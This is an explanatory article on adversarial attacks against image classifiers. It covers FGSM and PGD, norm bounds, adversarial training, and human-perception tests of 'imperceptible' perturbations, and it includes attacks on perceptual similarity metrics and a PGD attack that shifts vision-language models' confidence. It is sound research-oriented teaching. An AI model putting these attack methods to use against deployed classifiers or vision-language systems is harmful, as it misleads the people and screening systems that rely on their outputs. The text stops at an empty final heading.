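# Imperceptible attacks on image classifiers: robust models, attack success and clean accuracy

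## How image classifiers are attacked and how adversarial training defends them

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier mislabel it, without changing the label a person would correctly give it. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and it can be too small for a person comparing the two to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the training images afresh at every step and the network learns to classify the attacked versions correctly. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still ranks it as the most effective defence available. It stops many attacks but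 far from all, and it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures.

### Scores, losses and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A 32×32 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The network multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

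Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how bad the output is for a given image and its correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and very large when it is near zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a little against its gradient, many thousands of times.

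An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and change the image instead. The gradient with respect to the image has one number per colour value. If the number for a pixel's red value is positive, slightly brightening that red raises the loss; if it is negative, slightly darkening it does. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, computes all these numbers in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker can therefore learn which way to push each colour value to make the prediction worse, using about as much computation as one training step.

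### The discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated one with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser. They succeeded on every sample and every network they studied. One was AlexNet, a photograph classifier, and their best-known figure shows randomly chosen photographs that it all labels "ostrich" after a change that is hard to see. The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

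Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Some of the adversarial images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, a property known as transfer. Transfer rates varied widely. Examples built for one small network fooled a slightly larger one in 6.6% of cases, while stronger random noise never fooled it. Between two linear classifiers, the rate reached 87.1%.

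In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even a plain linear model is vulnerable to adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Early speculation had instead blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, and Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the examples lie in small "pockets" in the space of images, too rare for random sampling to hit.

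Their argument is short. Let the score be a weighted sum of the image's values, and let the attacker move each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative, because every term then pushes the score the same way. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score shifts by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n .$$

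A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, and each value changes by 4/255 (about 1.6% of the range) in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 0.0157 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6. In a two-class logistic model, that multiplies the odds by about 18 billion. If the signs of the changes were random, the terms would mostly cancel, and the typical shift with equal-sized weights would be about 0.06. The weight size of 0.01 is only an illustration, but in general the total effect grows with the number of values even when the limit on each value stays the same.

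A neural network is not linear, but one can treat its loss as linear close to a given image, with the gradient in the place of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a network's error rate to 87.15% this way, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. On MNIST they reached 89.4% error against a similar network with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, although people can still read the digits easily, according to the paper. The demonstration on photographs used a far smaller ε of 0.007.

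The linear explanation is exact for linear models, and FGSM raised the error rate of a logistic classifier from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s. Whether it also accounts for deep networks is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption using the fact that many networks are exactly linear within small regions of image space. If the explanation held as first stated, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the FGSM direction passed through more non-linearity than a random direction did. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), lists further conflicting findings, some against the non-linear explanation and some against the linear one. The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that many tiny changes can add up to a large one and that a single gradient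 is often enough to find such a combination.

### Norms, bounds and datasets

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace it, so every claim about robustness needs a limit on the perturbation, and hence a way of measuring it. Two norms dominate. For a perturbation δ with values $\delta_i$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

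The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an image is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the change's ordinary Euclidean length. A norm bound, again written ε, limits one of these. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, no colour value can change by more than 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, but all of them can change by that much at once.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds allow quite different attacks. If all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image move by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 bound for such images is 0.5, which lets an attacker change every value by only about 2.3/255 if the change is spread evenly. But the attacker could also change a single value by half the entire range, which an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness under one bound does not by itself establish robustness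 under the other.

Most experiments use three datasets. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The common version of ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks often take as input at 224×224 pixels. The bounds on how much an attack may change an image have also become conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed them for a public leaderboard of robust models, using thresholds from earlier papers. A "robust model" here is an adversarially trained classifier, and its robustness holds only for the kind of attack it was trained against, unless someone shows more. The thresholds rest on the premise that no change within the bound should alter an image's true label, which depends on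 human viewers and cannot be established by a formula.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted the leaderboard's adversarially trained models for each combination of dataset and bound. The lengths in the third column follow from the bounds, assuming 224×224 images for ImageNet.

| Dataset and bound | Values per image | Longest ℓ2 change allowed | Robust models counted by Bunzel |
|---|---|---|---|
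| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 38 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 | 30 |

Of the 186 models, 166 belong to ℓ∞ settings, and much of what researchers know about adversarial training concerns that one norm.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes one long step along a direction computed at the original image. By the end of the step the gradient may point somewhere else. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes the gradient anew each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method for both attack and training. Under an ℓ∞ bound it runs as follows:

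1. Add a random perturbation within the bound to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project: if a value has strayed more than ε from its original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
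5. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

(The method climbs the loss. It has "descent" in its name because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

For example, suppose a colour value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε at 8 and α at 2. The random start may move it to 103. If its gradient stays positive, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless its gradient changes sign, which may well happen because the other 3,071 values are changing too. For an ℓ2 bound, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long.

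Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of size 2 and tested with 20 steps. Practice has changed little since. *SORA* (2026) uses either ten steps of 2/255 or, in a variant that needs less compute, two steps of 4/255.

PGD increases the loss step by step from a random start, so it could get stuck on a low peak and miss a much higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attack with access only to gradients would not do much better than PGD. Five images are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the conjecture does not rule out isolated peaks that no gradient leads to.

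### Clean and robust accuracy, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's bound. An image the model misclassifies before any attack counts against both.

Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy under a norm bound is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. A poorly tuned attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, so the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as its standard test. Certified robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within the bound changes the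 prediction on a given image. Counting the images that have such a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a very low one.

A standard model, trained only on unaltered images, has essentially no robust accuracy. An early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists one with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

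A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Without this access, a black-box attacker must either send images to the classifier and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer to the target. The leaderboard assumes a white-box attacker, which is harder to defend against.

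### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training on attacked images, giving equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version. This reduced an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on clean digits also fell slightly. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates on FGSM examples of 86.2% and 90.4% in two trials. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training. When Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

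Their own method starts from a statement of the goal:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations for the δ that makes the loss on one image largest. The outer part is the training, which looks for the weights θ that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ can change its classification. This guarantee applies only to perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$ and requires the true maximum loss, but PGD gives only an estimate, which may be too low.

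Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights by gradient descent on the loss for the perturbed images. By the time an image is used again, the weights have changed and its old perturbation is out of date, so the attack starts over from a new random point.

The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, guarantees that it does when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks satisfy neither condition, and rely instead on their observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Network size also mattered. Small networks that learned well from clean images sometimes predicted one class for every image under PGD training. For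 CIFAR-10, the team made the layers ten times wider.

The resulting network, attacked within ℓ∞ 8/255, had these accuracies:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues | Where the attacker's gradients come from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
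| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained robust copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only (black-box) | 86.0% |

With ordinary training the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images, so the defence lowered clean accuracy from the start. Someone who tested this network only with examples made for a standard model, as in the last row, would have seen accuracy drop by about one point and might have concluded that the network was robust. An attacker with the weights could defeat it on nearly half of the images it otherwise got right. The conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well in this one case. The early leaderboard lists the team's model, at 87.14% clean accuracy, with 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original figure. Later models have reached much higher robust accuracy, up to 75.28% for the best CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's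 count.

### What the training costs in computation

Every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass, so computation grows with the number of steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten steps takes 9 times as much computation as a regular one. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) work out to roughly 13 seconds per pass over the training data with three PGD steps and about 110 seconds with forty.

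Several groups have tried to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, replay each batch several times, updating the perturbation and the weights together, and make proportionally fewer passes over the data. They say this takes nearly the same computation as standard training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the "free" method still needed over 10 hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, where standard training takes minutes and hours, respectively. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) questions whether every training image needs a full attack, since some may contribute less to robustness than others.

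Available computing power often determines what experiments researchers run on large images. For ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) cuts the inner attack from ten steps to three to save computation, and it says adversarial training at that scale remains limited because it requires so much computation. Even for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels, the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues took 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Of the 186 robust models in Bunzel's count, 156 classify images of that size.

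## What it means for a change to be imperceptible

Papers on adversarial examples usually describe changes within a norm bound, a numerical limit on the size of the change, as "imperceptible". That word is a claim about people, and it can mean three things. An altered image is *indistinguishable* if a person who sees it beside the original cannot find the difference. It is *inconspicuous* if a person who sees it alone does not suspect tampering. It is *label-preserving* if people still give it the label they gave the original.

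Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a chair in front of a white wall and turns the wall a believable pale green. Anyone who compares the two pictures will see the change, but on its own the new one looks like an ordinary photograph, and people still call it a chair. Neatly editing a handwritten 3 into an 8 also produces an inconspicuous image, but it changes the label. If the 3 is instead covered in heavy noise, the label stays the same but the change is conspicuous. Indistinguishability is the strictest property, because people who cannot tell two pictures apart will label them alike and find neither more suspicious.

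How an attacker's image must look depends on who will see it. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the example of airport staff who might spot a person in disguise. The staff have no original to compare with, so the disguise only has to look ordinary.

### Testing people

The direct way to test whether two images are indistinguishable is to make viewers choose between them. In the ABX version of this test, a viewer sees images A and B, then X, a copy of one of them, and must say which one X matches. Viewers who see no difference guess, and are right half the time on average. If viewers see the difference in a fraction $d$ of trials and guess in the rest, the expected share of correct answers is $d + (1-d)/2$. A score of 60% therefore means that they saw the difference in about 20% of trials.

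To test whether a change is inconspicuous, researchers should show viewers one image at a time, with altered and unaltered pictures in mixed order. Viewers rate each picture, say from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly genuine). Ratings of the unaltered pictures serve as the baseline, since people suspect some genuine photographs too. No viewer should see both versions of a picture, because they could then compare the two from memory.

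In a labelling test, participants choose a class from a list instead of using a rating scale. Sharif and colleagues showed original images to one group and altered versions to another. They reasoned that if the groups disagree about what a picture shows, the two versions are certainly dissimilar, but if they agree, the versions are only likely to be similar. Agreement is weaker evidence because people can recognise a cat under a good deal of noise.

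Viewing time affects all these tests. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) discusses an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which perturbations built to fool several classifiers also fooled people who had only a limited time to look. The perturbations were visible but did not change the true class; one made a cat look like a dog. Borji points out that the effect was small, that other distortions such as blur might also produce it, and that later work on whether people and networks agree about adversarial images reached contradictory results. In principle, more time helps people both recognise the object under the noise and find the noise. A perturbation shown briefly is therefore less likely to pass a test of whether the label survives, but more likely to pass a test of whether the change is invisible. Participants in the study by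 Sharif and colleagues took about six minutes over 25 images, or about 14 seconds each, including a question on how confident they were.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If people's answers to original and altered images do not differ significantly, that does not show the change is imperceptible. A significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. Small studies seldom produce surprising data, so the fewer people a researcher recruits, the more likely the study is to miss a real difference.

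If viewers in a two-option forced-choice test answer correctly in 54 of 100 trials, the result is well within the range expected from guessing. But it is also compatible with a true rate of 62%, at which viewers would see the change in about a quarter of trials.

In Sharif and colleagues' study, people labelled 93% of unaltered pictures correctly and 89% of attacked ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the distance they had used was a reasonable bound. But the two groups had only 25 and 38 members, so the attack could still have reduced people's accuracy by four percentage points or several more. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference.

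Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no difference worth caring about. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would still be negligible, and then tries to rule out everything beyond it. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With a margin of ±0.2 on the five-point scale, one test has to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is −0.2 or lower, and the other the hypothesis that it is 0.2 or higher. For an observed difference $D$ with standard error $SE$, the two statistics are

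$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{D + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{0.2 - D}{SE},$$

and in large samples both must exceed 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. This happens exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

In two invented studies, viewers rate unaltered images 0.10 points more genuine than altered ones on average:

| | Large study | Small study |
|---|---|---|
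| Mean difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.02 to 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| Standard error | 0.049 | 0.122 |
| $t_{\text{lower}}$ | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| $t_{\text{upper}}$ | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The large study shows equivalence. Its interval excludes zero, so people do respond to the alteration, but by less than the margin. The small study is inconclusive because its interval contains both zero and 0.3, which is outside the margin. Many readers would still take the inclusion of zero as favorable to the attacker. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, the large study needs about 850 ratings of each kind of image and the small one about 135.

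A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can make almost any change pass. An average can also hide a few obvious failures. If 95 of 100 altered images look perfect and the other five lose three points each, the mean loss is 0.15 points, which is still inside the margin.

### Pixel norms

No one can run such studies on every altered image. One pass of adversarial training over CIFAR-10 alone produces 50,000 of them. Researchers therefore use formulas in place of people, most often the family of norms

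$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

which gives the ℓ2 norm at $p=2$ and approaches the ℓ∞ norm as $p$ grows. By convention, ℓ0 counts the values, or sometimes the pixels, that have changed at all.

According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Goodfellow and colleagues originally chose ℓ∞ based on the idea that digital devices do not register changes below a certain size, not on human eyesight. The paper calls this reasonable but arbitrary, because a human observer responds to the number of changed pixels as well as to the largest change. The argument also does not extend to a change of 8/255, because any ordinary image file records a change of eight steps. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 papers and found that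 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

Sharif and colleagues argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because a slight shift or rotation changes nearly all of an image's pixel values but barely changes how it looks. In two such examples, each 32×32 pixels, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ, the ℓ2 distance is at least 15.83 and the ℓ∞ distance is at least 0.87. The usual bounds for images of that size are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.031 for ℓ∞. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same observation and proposes limiting attacks by formulas closer to human perception instead.

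Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online to show that a small norm is not sufficient either. The participants labeled digits from MNIST or photographs from CIFAR-10. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images attacked in the ordinary way to fool a robust network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals but designed to mislead people as well. For ℓ0, a team member made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of each digit's 784 pixels on average. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the researchers used a program to steer the attack towards images with low structural similarity to the original, a measure explained below.

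| Norm and distance from the original | Unaltered images labelled correctly | Attacked images labelled correctly | Images built to mislead people, labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People were also confident about the edited digits, with an average confidence of 4.19 on a five-point scale. If a defender trains a network on images like these with the original labels, the network learns to assign labels that don't match what people see.

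The distances are large by today's standards. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual bound for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual one. The experiment refutes the general rule that a change with a small norm preserves an image's appearance, but it does not show that a change within 8/255 can alter what people see. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might be sufficient.

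### When people first notice a change

People may notice that a picture has changed long before they would label it differently. Sen and colleagues measured how large a change must be before people notice it. They took three photographs familiar from attack papers (a panda, a macaw and a cat), scaled them to 299×299 pixels, and prepared ten directions of change for each. Eight were handmade patterns that altered anywhere from one colour value of one pixel to all 268,203 values in the picture. The other two came from FGSM and PGD attacks on the Inception V3 classifier. In each trial, the participant pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time and submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. They could step back to the original at any time.

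The team recruited 68 people and kept 42, excluding the 26 who failed at least one of four attention checks. In each check, a picture abruptly turned noisy at step 20, and the participant had to stop within two steps of the change. Sessions averaged 33 minutes, or about a minute per trial.

If a formula matches human vision, the distance at which people first notice a change should be the same in every direction. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest of these distances by the smallest:

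$$\kappa(d) = \frac{\max_v d(x_v, x_0)}{\min_v d(x_v, x_0)},$$

where $x_0$ is the original and $x_v$ the just noticeably different image in direction $v$. A perfect measure would score 1. In 13.2% of cases the participant gave up without noticing anything, so the team estimated the ratio in two ways, once without those trials and once treating them as infinite distances. Across both methods and all three photographs, the ℓ∞ norm scored between 14 and 24, and the rarely used ℓ3 norm between 6 and 20. The ℓ2 norm scored between 46 and 163. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up all the changes, the ratio was never below 23,000.

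Because of this mismatch, a bound of 8/255 can allow visible changes and rule out attacks that people don't notice. On the panda, people noticed the FGSM perturbation when the largest change was only 4 steps, half of what the bound allows. On the cat, they did not notice a change to a small central rectangle of 96 pixels until it reached 35 steps, although the classifier misclassified the cat as a lynx from 20 steps, which is already above the bound.

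The ratios call for some caution because they come from only three photographs, and each depends on just two of the ten directions, which include changes to a single colour value that about half the participants never noticed. Participants could also look back at the original, which someone inspecting pictures in practice may not have. The panda result does not depend on the ratios, and it shows that perturbations of 8/255 and of 4/255, the usual bound for ImageNet, can be plainly distinguishable from the original on a normal-sized photograph.

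### Structural similarity and colour difference

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images in brightness, contrast and pattern. For a window with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each image, and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ between them,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}.$$

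The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly uniform. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM comes closer to human vision than an ℓp norm does because its score depends on the texture beneath the change. If an attacker moves every value in a window up or down by 8 at random, the contrast factor in a flat patch of sky, where $\sigma_x = 0$, falls to $C_2/(64+C_2)$, which is 0.48 with the common choice of $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2$. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 50, all three factors stay near 1 and the score is about 0.99. People also see noise more easily against a smooth background, but the change has the same ℓp norm in both patches.

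But SSIM compares windows at fixed positions, so small movements lower it sharply. In Sharif and colleagues' paper, a shifted and rotated picture of a horse scores only 0.36 against its original. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, and two portraits with different faces scored 0.95. Adding uniform noise to the same pictures gave scores of 0.77 and 0.87, so the noisy copies scored as less similar to their originals than pictures with a different animal or face did. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the ratio for one minus SSIM was above 11,000 on every photograph.

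Colour-difference formulas address another weakness of norms. The same numerical step in red, green or blue is easier to see in some colours than in others. CIEDE2000, a standard of the International Commission on Illumination, first converts two colours into coordinates for lightness, chroma (how vivid a colour is) and hue. It then combines the differences:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{\Delta L}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta C}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta H}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\tfrac{\Delta C}{S_C}\,\tfrac{\Delta H}{S_H}}.$$

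The scaling terms $S$ grow where human eyes are less sensitive, such as among vivid colours, and $R_T$ corrects an irregularity in the blues. The smallest difference people can see between two plain patches side by side is about 1.

CIEDE2000 measures whether two plain patches of colour are distinguishable, which is a poor guide to whether a whole image is inconspicuous. Applied to a photograph pixel by pixel, the formula does not account for neighbouring pixels, so it gives a scattered speckle the same average as a smooth tint of equal strength. Shifting a picture by one pixel produces large differences along every edge. The green wall also scores badly, although nobody who sees it alone would suspect anything.

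### LPIPS, and attacks on it

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network trained to recognise objects. Both images pass through the network, and the formula compares the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. If $\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, scaled to unit length, then

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat a^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right)\right\|_2^2 .$$

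Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer $l$. The weights $w_l$, fitted to human judgements, set how much each feature counts. A score of 0 means no difference.

Those judgements come from the BAPPS dataset, in which people saw a reference image and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports agreement scores for several formulas on this dataset. LPIPS with the AlexNet network scores 69.8%, against 63.2% for ℓ2 and 63.1% for SSIM. Where all five viewers chose the same version, the scores rise to 92.4%, 79.7% and 80.8%. LPIPS is clearly the best of the three at judging which of two distortions is worse, but these judgements don't give an LPIPS value below which people stop seeing a difference.

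The networks inside LPIPS, like the classifiers, are sensitive to adversarial perturbations. *R-LPIPS* (2023) notes that similarity measures built on deep networks inherit this sensitivity along with the networks' useful features. To test how serious the problem is, Ghildyal and Liu took the 12,227 BAPPS cases in which people unanimously chose the same version as closer to the reference, and perturbed that version until the similarity measure ranked it as the more distant one. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most about 4 steps out of 255, on images of 64×64 pixels. A second attack could change only one pixel, by any amount.

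| Measure | Agreement with unanimous viewers | Correct rankings reversed by PGD | Correct rankings reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS (network-based) | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |

The attacks also transfer. Ghildyal and Liu first used a method called stAdv to warp images slightly and raise their LPIPS score, then added 20 steps of PGD. The resulting images reversed between 10% and 43% of the correct rankings of 18 other measures. The inventors of stAdv had tested its visibility on people, but Ghildyal and Liu did not run a viewer study for this experiment or their others. They inspected the perturbations themselves and judged them invisible.

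These attacks all raise the LPIPS score of an image that looks unchanged to people, which is a nuisance for a defender who screens images by LPIPS. Someone who uses LPIPS to certify that an attack is invisible has the opposite worry, that a visibly altered image will get a low score. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks human opinion well on adversarial images, but good agreement on average does not protect against an attacker who targets LPIPS itself.

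In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) consider an attacker who adds a small perturbation to a visibly distorted picture to improve its quality score. They measured the rank correlation between scores and human ratings, which is 1 when both put the pictures in the same order. For LPIPS, it was 0.893 on clean data and 0.239 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Plain adversarial training raised the correlation under attack only to 0.266.

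Their own measure, BiRQA, combines SSIM with maps of colour difference, texture and local detail. To make it more robust, they attack eight of the 16 images in each training batch and leave the other eight clean. The human ratings of the clean images form a scale, and training penalises any attacked image whose score falls outside the interval between its two nearest neighbours on that scale. The hardened BiRQA reaches 0.941 on clean data and 0.597 under AutoAttack. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can still scramble much of the order. The method assumes that a perturbation within the bound is invisible or only slightly visible, so it is not evidence that 8/255 is invisible.

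### How visible is 8/255?

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, give a sense of how large the standard bound is. They used PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 on four vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, to change how confident a model appeared without changing its answer. The attack used almost the whole bound, and they compared the resulting pictures with two harmless edits.

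| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS (lower is closer) | Mean SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG re-encoding at quality 95, nearly lossless | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes images about eleven times as much as the JPEG compression does and slightly less than the crop does. The crop's low SSIM is weak evidence of visibility, because SSIM drops whenever pixels move. Individual images also vary widely around the averages, with single images reaching an LPIPS of 0.385 and an SSIM of 0.666. Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that the perturbation can be seen on close inspection in a minority of items, and they "make no claim of invisibility".

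No viewers took part in this comparison, so it has the faults of both formulas. Its result still agrees with the panda result in Sen and colleagues' experiment. At 8/255, a careful viewer who has the original to compare can sometimes see the change. Neither result suggests that people would misidentify what the picture shows.

### Whether it matters that people cannot see the change

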